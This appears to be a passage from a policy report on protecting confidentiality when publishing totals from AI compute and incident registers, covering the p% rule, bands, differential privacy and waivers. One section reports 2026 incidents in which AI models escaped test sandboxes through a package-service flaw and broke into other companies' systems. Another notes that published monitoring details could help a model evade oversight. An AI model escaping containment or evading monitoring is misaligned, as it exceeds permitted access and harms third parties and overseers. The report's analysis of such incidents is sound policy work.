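The errors in B's estimates may not be independent. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for different companies share a source of uncertainty, the total number of Nvidia chips. If that number is too high, the estimates for Nvidia's customers will tend to be too high together, and B's errors will not cancel. An official total removes some of this shared uncertainty, which makes A's figure easier to estimate. Suppose an analyst is confident that A has between 34 and 38 percent of all the chips, but knows only that the total lies between 8,000 and 12,000. A could have anything from 2,720 to 4,560. Once the collector publishes the total of 10,000, the analyst can narrow this to between 3,400 and 3,800, and both ends of that range are within 6 percent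 of the truth. The p% rule does not cover this risk, because it tests only what a reporter could learn by subtraction, and the analyst filed no return to subtract.

The danger is smaller for real developers today, at least if their rivals rely on public estimates. If DeepMind learned the exact total for the five developers, it could subtract its own figure and Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI to estimate OpenAI's. But the estimates for Anthropic and Meta are so uncertain that the result would be less precise than Epoch AI's direct estimate for OpenAI. However, Epoch AI says that its work is no substitute for the industry research that analysts sell privately, and DeepMind's parent company can afford to buy that research.

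### Changes from one quarter to the next

Suppose A opens a data centre with 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the other seven firms' holdings don't change that quarter. The published total rises from 10 million to 10.9 million. Both totals easily pass the p% rule. But a data centre of that size attracts newspaper coverage, so any reader can subtract one total from the other and learn the capacity of A's new data centre.

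The same can happen to other firms over the following year.

| Quarter | Firm that opens a site | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 10,000 |
| First | A | 10,900 |
| Second | B | 11,600 |
| Third | C | 12,000 |
| Fourth | D | 12,300 |

A reader who follows the news can work out the size of all four sites. To prevent this, the collector has to test the change between two totals as it would any other cell. In the first quarter, only one firm contributes to the change, so the cell fails both the threshold rule and the p% rule.

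If the collector published once a year, it would reveal only that the total had risen by 2,300. B could subtract its own 700 and conclude that A had added at most 1,600, which is 78 percent above the true figure. An annual total is therefore much safer here, but it would be little use to a government that wanted early warning of a sudden build-up.

Firms also retire old chips, which can hide a new site. If C switched off 300 in the quarter when A added 900, the total would rise by only 600, and a reader who knew only about A's new site would underestimate its size by a third. The p% rule assumes that no contribution is negative, so the collector can't rely on the usual formula in a quarter when some holdings fall.

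A register can define a holding as chips delivered or chips in operation, and the choice affects how easily readers can match a rise in the total to a particular site. Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. Epoch AI estimated that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming a three-month delay. If the register counts operating chips, the total will jump just as newspapers report a site's opening. Counting chips on delivery makes the jump earlier and harder to match.

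### Firms that know one another's figures

If B and C pool what they know, they have to estimate only the 2,500 held by D to H. An estimate accurate to about 22 percent would let them work out A's holding to within 15 percent. To do the same alone, B would have to estimate the total held by C to H to within 13.5 percent.

Competition law discourages rivals from exchanging figures like these, but AI companies often learn them in the ordinary course of business. A cloud company knows how much capacity each customer rents from it, so Google knows DeepMind's figure and much of Anthropic's. SpaceX has also begun to rent capacity to Anthropic and Google. If the invented register counted the chips each company used, and C rented all its chips from B, B would know C's 1,500 from its own invoices.

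To test each total as if B and C were one firm, the collector must know who supplies whom, so each return would have to name the firm's cloud providers. Those names would make an unlinked return much easier to recognise. For example, an unnamed user that rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave is very probably OpenAI.

### Europe's data-centre returns

The European Union already has a compulsory register that covers some of the same machines. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 400 H100s. Operators report yearly figures, including installed power, electricity consumption and water use. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, the figures for individual sites stay confidential, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

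This is a useful precedent for compulsory filing, but a government would learn little about AI from the returns. They measure electricity use without identifying the chips, so a country's total could represent new AI chips or old machines that store photographs. The operator may also be a landlord whose tenants own the computers. Even with every return, an official could not tell how much computing power OpenAI or Anthropic was using in Europe.

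The secrecy makes the directive less useful for saving energy, which is its purpose. A town deciding whether to accept a new data centre would like to compare it with existing ones, and a national average is a poor substitute. A national total may also give an operator little protection. In a small country with one very large data centre, the total installed power would be close to that site's own, just as A's chips dominated the total for the North. Planning documents may well give the site's power anyway.

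### Counting firms by capability

A capability return often puts a model in a category. Suppose the collector defines four levels of hacking ability, and each of the eight firms reports the level of its most capable model.

| Level | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 (highest) | 1 |

The p% rule cannot help here because each firm counts once, so there is no largest contribution to protect. A threshold rule with a minimum of three would withhold every cell except the second. The public would learn that three firms were at level 2 but not whether any had reached level 4, though finding that out was probably the reason for asking.

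A count of one identifies a firm as soon as that firm announces its level. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. If level 4 matched OpenAI's definition, most readers would assume the single firm was OpenAI. This would hardly harm OpenAI, which had already announced it, but readers would also learn that none of the other seven firms had reached the same level. If the count rose to two the next quarter, readers would know that a second firm had reached that level without announcing it, and could probably narrow the candidates to two or three.

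Large counts can be just as revealing. If all eight firms reported level 3, the table would disclose every firm's answer even though the cell passed the threshold rule. The same would happen if all eight said no to a question about whether a model had ever tried to disable its monitoring. A collector therefore has to check for empty and full cells as well as small ones.

Exact test scores make a developer easier to identify than categories do. Developers routinely publish results on tests such as SWE-Bench Pro, which measures programming ability, when they release a model. If an anonymous return contained the same score to one decimal place, a reader could look it up and find out whose it was. The collector could round the scores, but a model far ahead of the rest would still stand out.

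Some of the most useful information concerns models that developers use internally before the public knows about them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider the risks of disclosing more about these models. A model's family, or the share of computing power devoted to it, could reveal a firm's research strategy or alert rivals to a large training run long before release. The researchers suggest publishing only summaries or normalised figures, briefly delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. These measures protect what a developer reports but keep its name on the report. That may be more realistic than anonymity, because a regulator who learns that an unnamed firm's safeguards are failing doesn't know which firm to contact.

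### Results under coded names

In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested five publicly available models on tasks that included chemistry, biology and hacking. It published the results using colours as code names for the models, so readers could see how much the models differed without the report ranking the companies.

The colour code was never likely to stop a determined rival from identifying the models. Anyone can use a public model, so a competitor could run similar tests on the leading models and match each one's strengths and weaknesses to a colour. A developer that had tested its own model could first rule that one out. Codes protect an unreleased model better, because outsiders can't repeat the tests, but that protection weakens once the model is released.

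The collector also has to decide whether to keep the same code for each model throughout. If Red is the same model in every table, a reader can combine clues to its identity from its biology, hacking and programming results. Changing the colours from one table to the next prevents this, but it also hides whether the model that is best at biology is the one that is best at hacking, which a government worried about misuse would want to know.

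The institute has since published some results under models' real names. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a California hearing in August 2026 that the institute had published its own evaluation of the company's Mythos Preview (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A named result is more useful to a bank or power company deciding whether to trust a particular model. Replacing the name with a code would also have hidden little once Anthropic had announced the model.

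### California's anonymised incident report

SB 53 contains the clearest legal promise of anonymous reporting about AI incidents. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" every year from 1 January 2027. It has not yet published the first one. Each report will cover the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so some public reports may never be included.

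The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security. The section doesn't define "anonymized" or set a minimum number of incidents for a published figure. Each incident report gives a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a model in internal use. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, even a table of months and types could identify the companies.

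The best-known incidents of 2026 are already public under the companies' names. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they found a previously unknown flaw in the package service that was their only connection to the outside, then moved between machines until they reached the internet. If a state report mentioned a flaw in a package service and a break-in at a model library, readers could easily identify both companies even if it omitted every name. After the July break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. In each case, according to Guru, someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake.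 Meta also disclosed incidents. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in May, in which its agents had hijacked a German website.

The law may not have required anyone to report these incidents. It covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and dangerous deception by a model outside an evaluation. OpenAI's models were undergoing an evaluation, and nobody was hurt. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident had not met the threshold and that the state knew of that summer's break-ins because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, he gave no number. She said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

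The first report could therefore omit the year's most important incidents and still fail to disguise those it includes. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to widen the reporting duty to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his panel of experts proposed that developers report more kinds of incident and have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that the recommendations followed dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. With dozens of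 incidents to count instead of two or three, the office could publish a more informative table.

### What an anonymous incident report could still tell

KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, and pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. An anonymised count could answer this. If it came to 30 incidents and the public already knew of 24, readers would learn that six had stayed secret, but not which companies were responsible or how the models escaped.

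The total might not stay anonymous for long. Suppose five developers report six undisclosed incidents between them, and four of the developers announce that they have none. All six must then belong to the fifth. This can happen even if the state keeps a promise not to name any firm, because it can't easily stop the other firms from clearing their own names.

Patterns across incidents are safer to publish than descriptions of individual ones, and often more useful. A report could give the number of incidents that began with a badly configured test, how long they lasted, and whether the developer or the victim noticed first. In July Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. If victims often noticed first, legislators would have good reason to require better monitoring, whichever companies were involved. The report could also include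 the number of incidents that followed earlier warnings. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack. None of these figures would help a hacker, but a full account of an unrepaired flaw might.

Ziosi and her colleagues make a broader case for SB 53. They argue that policymakers may choose bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but may leave people unprotected if they wait, so a law that produces evidence is valuable in itself. An annual table of causes would be such evidence. Its value would depend on how the office sorted the incidents, which the Carnegie report lists among the choices California still has to make.

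Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably help the state more than anything it received under SB 53. They have been more detailed, but the companies chose what to include. OpenAI allowed outside investigators to examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. The disclosures also began only after Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems. A compulsory return could cover the earlier weeks and the incidents that no victim noticed.

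Anonymity gives companies a reason not to publish their own incidents. A company that publishes them attracts press coverage, while one that reports only to the state is counted in a table without being named. If the state wants companies to keep publishing detailed accounts, it should not make doing so worse for them than reporting privately. It could, for example, withhold a company's name only while information about the incident would help attackers.

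Newsom's panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A collector could add up these figures and publish a total that no rival could break down, but the total might still do harm. Charnock and colleagues worry that public evidence of a large shift towards internal use could lead competitors to speed up their own research. If the total doubled in a quarter, every developer would see that others were putting much more computing power into automation, even if it couldn't tell which ones.

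## What to do when no safe total exists

When a total would expose a firm, the collector can limit who reads the returns or publish something less exact. The choices below run roughly from least to most revealing, though the answer to a badly chosen yes-or-no question can reveal more than a wide numerical range.

### Letting named officials read the returns

The most cautious choice is to publish nothing and let a few named officials read the returns. McKernon and colleagues recommended starting their model registry this way. They feared that public entries would show saboteurs where the hardware was, help people misuse the models and encourage developers to race one another. They also expected a private registry to meet less resistance from AI companies and raise fewer legal questions, so a government could set it up sooner.

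Researchers, customers and voters learn nothing from such a register, and can't tell whether officials are using it well. This is a serious drawback if the purpose was to inform the public, but a minor one if officials need to act on a single firm's return, since a total would not have helped them do that.

A confidential report is less protected when more officials can read it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share such reports over a platform built for financial regulation. Narayan argues that early warning would help states prepare, since some of the worst risks may appear before a model reaches the public. Laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. But suppose ten officials in each state can read a report, and each independently has a 1 percent chance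 of leaking it in a year. The chance of a leak that year is about 10 percent with one state and 33 percent with four. A state could reduce this risk by sending the others a short warning and releasing the full report only to an office that can act on it.

### Yes-or-no answers

The collector can instead publicly answer a fixed question, such as whether any firm holds more than 3 million H100-equivalents. In the invented register, the answer is yes. The answer gives no name or figure, but everyone in the industry knows that A is the largest firm, so they learn that A holds more than 3 million. A "yes" at a threshold of 1 million would also be about A, but it would do no harm because A's 3.6 million is so far above that threshold.

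Questions about capabilities work differently, because outsiders may not know which firm leads. If four firms could plausibly have a model that breaks into computer systems unaided, readers who see a "yes" can only guess which of the four it came from, but if only one firm could, they can identify it.

An answer of "no" also reveals an upper limit on A's holding. If the collector said that no firm had passed 4 million, readers would know that A had at most 4 million, which is only 11 percent above its true holding. The threshold would have to be at least 4.14 million to keep the error at 15 percent or more. The collector must also limit the number of questions. A legislator who knew that A had between zero and 10 million could halve the range with each question, and seven questions would narrow it to about 80,000. The law should therefore fix the questions before the firms file.

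McKernon and colleagues would let the public check only whether a particular model is in the registry. They want to require businesses to use only registered models, and businesses can't comply unless they can check. But developers would have to register a model before releasing it, so a rival could search for rumoured names and find out about unreleased models. The public search should therefore cover only models already on the market.

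Threshold answers are most useful when the government has promised to act once a firm crosses the threshold. The public then needs to know whether a firm has crossed it more than it needs the figure itself. Servers running a secure multi-party computation could produce the answer without anyone seeing the returns.

### Wide bands

A band gives the range in which a total lies. In the North, A has 1,200 of the 1,380 thousand H100-equivalents, and B can get an upper limit for A by subtracting its own 150 from the top of the published range. If the total is rounded to the nearest 100, the published figure is 1,400, so the total is at most 1,450 and A has at most 1,300. That limit is only 8 percent above A's true figure. If the total is rounded to the nearest 500, the published figure is 1,500, so the total is at most 1,750 and A has at most 1,600, which is 33 percent above the true figure. Only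 the wider rounding passes the collector's 15 percent test, and an electricity planner could still use the result.

The collector should fix the edges of its bands before it sees the returns. If it always printed a range 10 percent either side of the true figure, readers could take the midpoint and recover the figure exactly.

Suppose the national bands run from 7 to 9 million, 9 to 11 million and 11 to 13 million, and the total of 10 million falls in the middle one. An analyst who is confident that A has between 34 and 38 percent of the chips can then put its holding between 3.06 and 4.18 million. That range runs from 15 percent below A's actual holding to 16 percent above it, so these bands are just wide enough.

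Readers can estimate the total more precisely when it crosses from one published band into the next. Suppose B opens a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents and the total rises from 10.9 to 11.6 million, crossing the edge at 11 million. A reader who knows the size of the site can tell that the new total lies between 11 and 11.7 million, a range of 700,000 instead of 2 million. Publishing once a year makes it harder to match a crossing to one site.

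Bands hide most of the detail. A could add 900,000 H100-equivalents to a total of 10 million without changing the band. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Census Bureau, told NPR in a story on Montana Public Radio's website that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He was talking about population figures for drawing electoral districts, where small areas matter a great deal, but a rough size may be enough for a national register of chips.

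### Growth rates and late figures

Some users care more about how fast computing power is growing than about how much there is. The collector could give them an index, with the starting total set at 100. Suppose the national total starts at 10 million H100-equivalents, A adds 900,000, and nobody else adds any. The index rises to 109. It shows no absolute quantities, but a reader who knows the size of A's new site can divide 900,000 by 9 percent to recover the starting total, then convert every other figure in the series.

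Averaging the firms' growth rates gives A and H equal weight. A grew by 25 percent that quarter and the others by nothing, so the average is about 3 percent. But if newspapers reported that only A had expanded, readers could multiply the average by eight to get A's growth rate. The average is therefore safe to publish only when several firms expand at once, by amounts that outsiders don't know.

Firms can also leave out quantities by reporting shares. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report the percentage of their computing power for running models that goes to internal models, averaged over a month. They think such summaries are feasible because Anthropic already tracks the growth of its computing power for its own purposes. Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures also use percentages.

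Delaying publication protects a figure only if the figure goes out of date. Suppose rivals know A's holding grows by 50 to 150 percent a year, and the collector publishes the 3.6 million late.

| Delay | Range for A's current holding | Distance of either end from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4.0 to 4.5 million | 6% |
| One year | 5.4 to 9.0 million | 25% |
| Two years | 8.1 to 22.5 million | 47% |

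A delay of three months would barely inconvenience a rival, whereas a year would be some protection. Historians and economists can use year-old figures, but a government watching for a sudden build-up can't. (Testing returns over a longer period, as USDA did with its 60-day window, would not help here, because the same firms hold the chips every day.)

Delay works better for facts that a firm will soon reveal anyway. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators and auditors immediately how an internal model is related to a public one, and tell everyone else a little later. Developers have little reason to hide that relationship once the new model is on sale.

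### Adding noise

A collector can also add a random number, called noise, to a total before publishing it. Statisticians like noise partly because withholding totals instead can leave large gaps and still reveal confidential figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds more than 60 percent of the 3.6 million cells in its quarterly figures on jobs and wages, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025). Even then, a reader may be able to work out a withheld cell if a state publishes extra figures. The bureau shares ownership of these data with 53 states and territories, which barely coordinate. The offices that run the new state AI laws could easily have the same problem.

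Differential privacy is a way of measuring how much protection noise gives. A method of publishing figures, *M*, satisfies it if, for any two sets of returns *D* and *D′* that differ by one firm, and any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*].

The collector chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no published figure can be more than 2.7 times as likely with A's return in the total as without it. So if a rival thought there was a 50 percent chance that A's 3,600 was in the total, the published figure could raise that to 73 percent at most. This limit holds whatever else the rival knows, which is the main advantage over the p% rule.

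The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale is the largest difference that one firm can make to the total, divided by ε. To hide A's whole 3,600 at ε = 1, the scale has to be 3,600, and the standard deviation is √2 times that:

√2 × 3,600 ≈ 5,100.

The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about half the register's total of 10,000. The published figure would be wrong by more than 2,500 half the time, and about 3 percent of the time it would be negative. Users would want to know the scale of the noise, but if the collector set it at A's exact holding, announcing it would reveal that holding. The collector would instead have to choose a limit that no firm was likely to exceed, such as 5,000, which raises the standard deviation to about 7,100.

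Publishing repeatedly makes the problem worse, because the values of ε add up. After four quarterly totals at ε = 1, the limit of 2.7 becomes *e*⁴, or about 55. Keeping the year's total ε at 1 would require four times as much noise in each quarter.

The collector might accept weaker protection. Nobody doubts that A has chips, so it may be enough to stop rivals from telling whether A has 3,600 or 15 percent more. Hiding only that difference of 540 lowers the standard deviation of the noise to about 760, or 8 percent of the total. A single annual figure with that much noise would be usable. With the same yearly protection, four quarterly figures would each have noise with a standard deviation of about 31 percent of the total.

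### Weaker promises for the largest firm

Ordinary differential privacy works better for surveys of people, each of whom counts once, than for business figures, where a few firms supply most of the total. Webb and colleagues point out that the noise needed to hide an employer the size of Disneyland would make many statistics unusable. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for such data in which each firm's protection depends on its size.

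The collector publishes a formula, *P*, that assigns a maximum privacy loss to every possible return *r*. The loss measures how much the published results could change if that return were absent. Formally, for two sets of returns that differ only by *r*, the method must satisfy

*d*_α(*M*(*D*), *M*(*D′*)) ≤ α × *P*(*r*) for every α > 1,

where *d*_α, the Rényi divergence, measures the distance between two probability distributions. Each firm can put its own return into the formula to find its protection. The collector doesn't publish the answers, since they would reveal the firms' sizes.

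Seeman and colleagues achieve this by splitting large returns into pieces and adding enough noise to hide one piece. A firm's privacy loss then grows with the square of the number of pieces. Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, give an example with pieces of up to 10 employees. A shop with 5 employees has a loss of 1, and a technology company with 10,000 has a loss of 1,000,000. They call such losses unacceptable.

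The same method gives these results for the invented register, with pieces of up to 150 thousand H100-equivalents.

| Firm | Holding | Pieces | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | 24 | 576 |
| B | 2,400 | 16 | 256 |
| C | 1,500 | 10 | 100 |
| D | 900 | 6 | 36 |
| E | 700 | 5 | 25 |
| F | 500 | 4 | 16 |
| G | 250 | 2 | 4 |
| H | 150 | 1 | 1 |

The noise now has a standard deviation of only 106, about 1 percent of the total, so the published figure is very accurate. H's holding is 1.4 times the standard deviation, so the noise hides it reasonably well, but A's is 34 times the standard deviation, so the noise hides almost nothing. A is protected because its rivals don't know what the other firms hold, just as it would be if the collector published the exact total.

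Finley and colleagues, two of whom work at the Census Bureau, have developed methods in which the privacy loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of a firm's influence. Each doubling in size then adds roughly the same amount to the loss instead of multiplying it by four. They tested the methods on simulated employment data and on USDA's survey of cattle numbers. Webb and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind either add more noise than necessary to totals or give a tiny business the same noise as a huge one. In their version, policymakers decide how much uncertainty there should be about a firm of each size.

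All these methods give the largest firm less protection than the smallest. Finley and colleagues defend this by arguing that large firms often have to publish the figures anyway, and so lose less from further disclosure. That argument is reasonable for payrolls but less convincing for AI chips, because A's holding is the one its competitors most want to know, and it doesn't appear in company accounts.

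A Commerce Department order bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise in new statistical products. It took effect on 4 June 2026 without public comment, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that it overrides the agencies' technical judgement. The Census Bureau had begun applying per-record privacy to its county business figures, and has since marked its page on that research as out of date. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that removing a useful tool doesn't remove the underlying trade-offs. He is right about large tables, where noise can save thousands of cells. A register of eight firms has much less to lose from the ban, because noise can't give firm A strong protection without ruining the total.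 The order doesn't bind California, New York or other federal departments.

### Asking the dominant firm

If protecting A is the only obstacle to publication, the collector can ask A to waive its secrecy. With A's consent, the collector could publish the exact total of 1,380 for the North. A could then subtract its own 1,200 and conclude that B had at most 180. B has 150, so A's estimate is 20 percent too high, and B still has the protection it was promised.

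But A might later announce its own figure. C could then subtract A's 1,200 and its own 30 from the total and find that B had exactly 150. The collector can't easily forbid a company to talk about its own chips, so it should get B's consent as well.

A firm should sign any waiver before the figures are known, and the waiver should cover a fixed period, such as two years. Otherwise the firm could agree to publication when the figures made it look good and refuse when they didn't, and readers could infer something about its figures from each gap. The collector should also keep refusals secret, because a firm may find it hard to refuse an office that can fine it, and even harder if the refusal will be public.

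Waivers suit a firm that has already told investors most of what the total would reveal. They are a poor basis for a permanent series, because the collector may be unable to keep publishing the total if the firm withdraws its waiver.

### Secret or named returns

Publishing each return under the firm's name gives users the most information but the firm the least protection. People disagree about whether AI developers' returns should be public.

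Supporters of secrecy argue that firms will be more candid if outsiders can't read what they file, and there is some reason to believe this for safety reports. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they have to disclose what they find. Published details of how a developer uses its models could also reveal trade secrets about its methods. Security may matter most, because a public description of a monitoring system could help people evade it, and could also help a model that had learned to do so.

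California and New York largely took this side when they exempted developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's exemption also covers reports from employees, who might otherwise fear that a newspaper could obtain what they wrote. The exemption applies only to the state, so a company may still publish its own report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish their reports with the sensitive parts removed, which would take little extra work because the reports already exist.

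Supporters of named disclosure reply that outsiders find problems that developers and officials miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence for outside scrutiny but not for publication, because Anthropic gave access to one expert and did not put the details on its website. A public record has other advantages, since customers can compare developers and anyone can check a later claim against an earlier one.

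They can also argue that much of the information is already public. Analysts already estimate how many chips firms have from accounts and building permits, and companies have described their own incidents at length. This argument is stronger for chip ownership than for chip use, which outsiders know much less about.

In practice, the two sides disagree about particular items. The table compares the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, who favour secrecy, with the one by Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure.

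| Item | McKernon and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is registered | Public | Not discussed |
| Computing power | Approved officials only | Summaries public; hours of chip use for regulators or outsiders bound to secrecy |
| What models can do | Approved officials only | Public in broad terms, including how internal models differ from released ones |
| AI's role in AI research | Not discussed | Types of task public; exact place in the training process for trusted outsiders |
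| Human review of changes to training | Not discussed | Proportion public |
| Safeguards | Approved officials only | General description public; details that would help an attacker restricted |

For now, Charnock and colleagues let developers decide exactly what to publish. They would start with four items: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

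In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work. Narayan's plan for sharing reports between states would also let more officials read returns without making them public.

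Other registers also publish part of each return and withhold the rest. McKernon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes which drugs it has approved but keeps proprietary trial data confidential. The EU's chemicals register publishes each substance's hazard labels but not its full composition.

For AI, a sensible division would be to publish developers' conduct by name and keep quantities and weaknesses secret. If a report doesn't name a developer that has a human expert review only 5 percent of changes to its training process, customers can't avoid that developer and journalists can't ask it why. The number of chips in a country, by contrast, is useful without any names, and a list of flaws in a monitoring system is most useful to the people who can repair them.

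### Choosing for the invented register

The collector of the invented register could work through the choices as follows.

1. Decide who has to act. If officials may need to inspect A, or warn it that someone is stealing its model, they need its named return. The collector keeps sealed returns that ten named officials may open.
2. Test the exact total, and assume that rivals are well informed. B could then work out A's holding to within about 11 percent. The collector wanted at least 15, so it doesn't publish the 10 million.
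3. Try a band with fixed edges. The collector announces that the total is between 9 and 11 million. It publishes again only after a year, when the total has reached 12.3 million and the band is 11 to 13 million.
4. Check everything it publishes together. If it printed a band of 1 to 2 million for the North and exact figures for the other three regions, readers could add them up and put the national total between 9.62 and 10.62 million. This would undo the national band. It prints bands a million wide for every region instead, which add up to between 8 and 12 million and reveal nothing new about the national total.
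5. Answer a yes-or-no question only if the answer triggers something. Suppose the law requires a special inspection of any firm with more than 5 million H100-equivalents. The collector can safely answer "no" while A has 3.6 million. By the time A has 4.5 million, the same "no" gives rivals a limit only 11 percent too high, and a "yes" will name A. The legislature has to accept this when it sets the threshold.
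6. Ask for consent if users still need an exact figure. For the North, the collector asks both A and B, and keeps the band if either refuses.
7. Publish under a firm's name only what is useless without it. The collector names each firm alongside its safeguards and its rate of human review, and leaves its chips in the sealed return.
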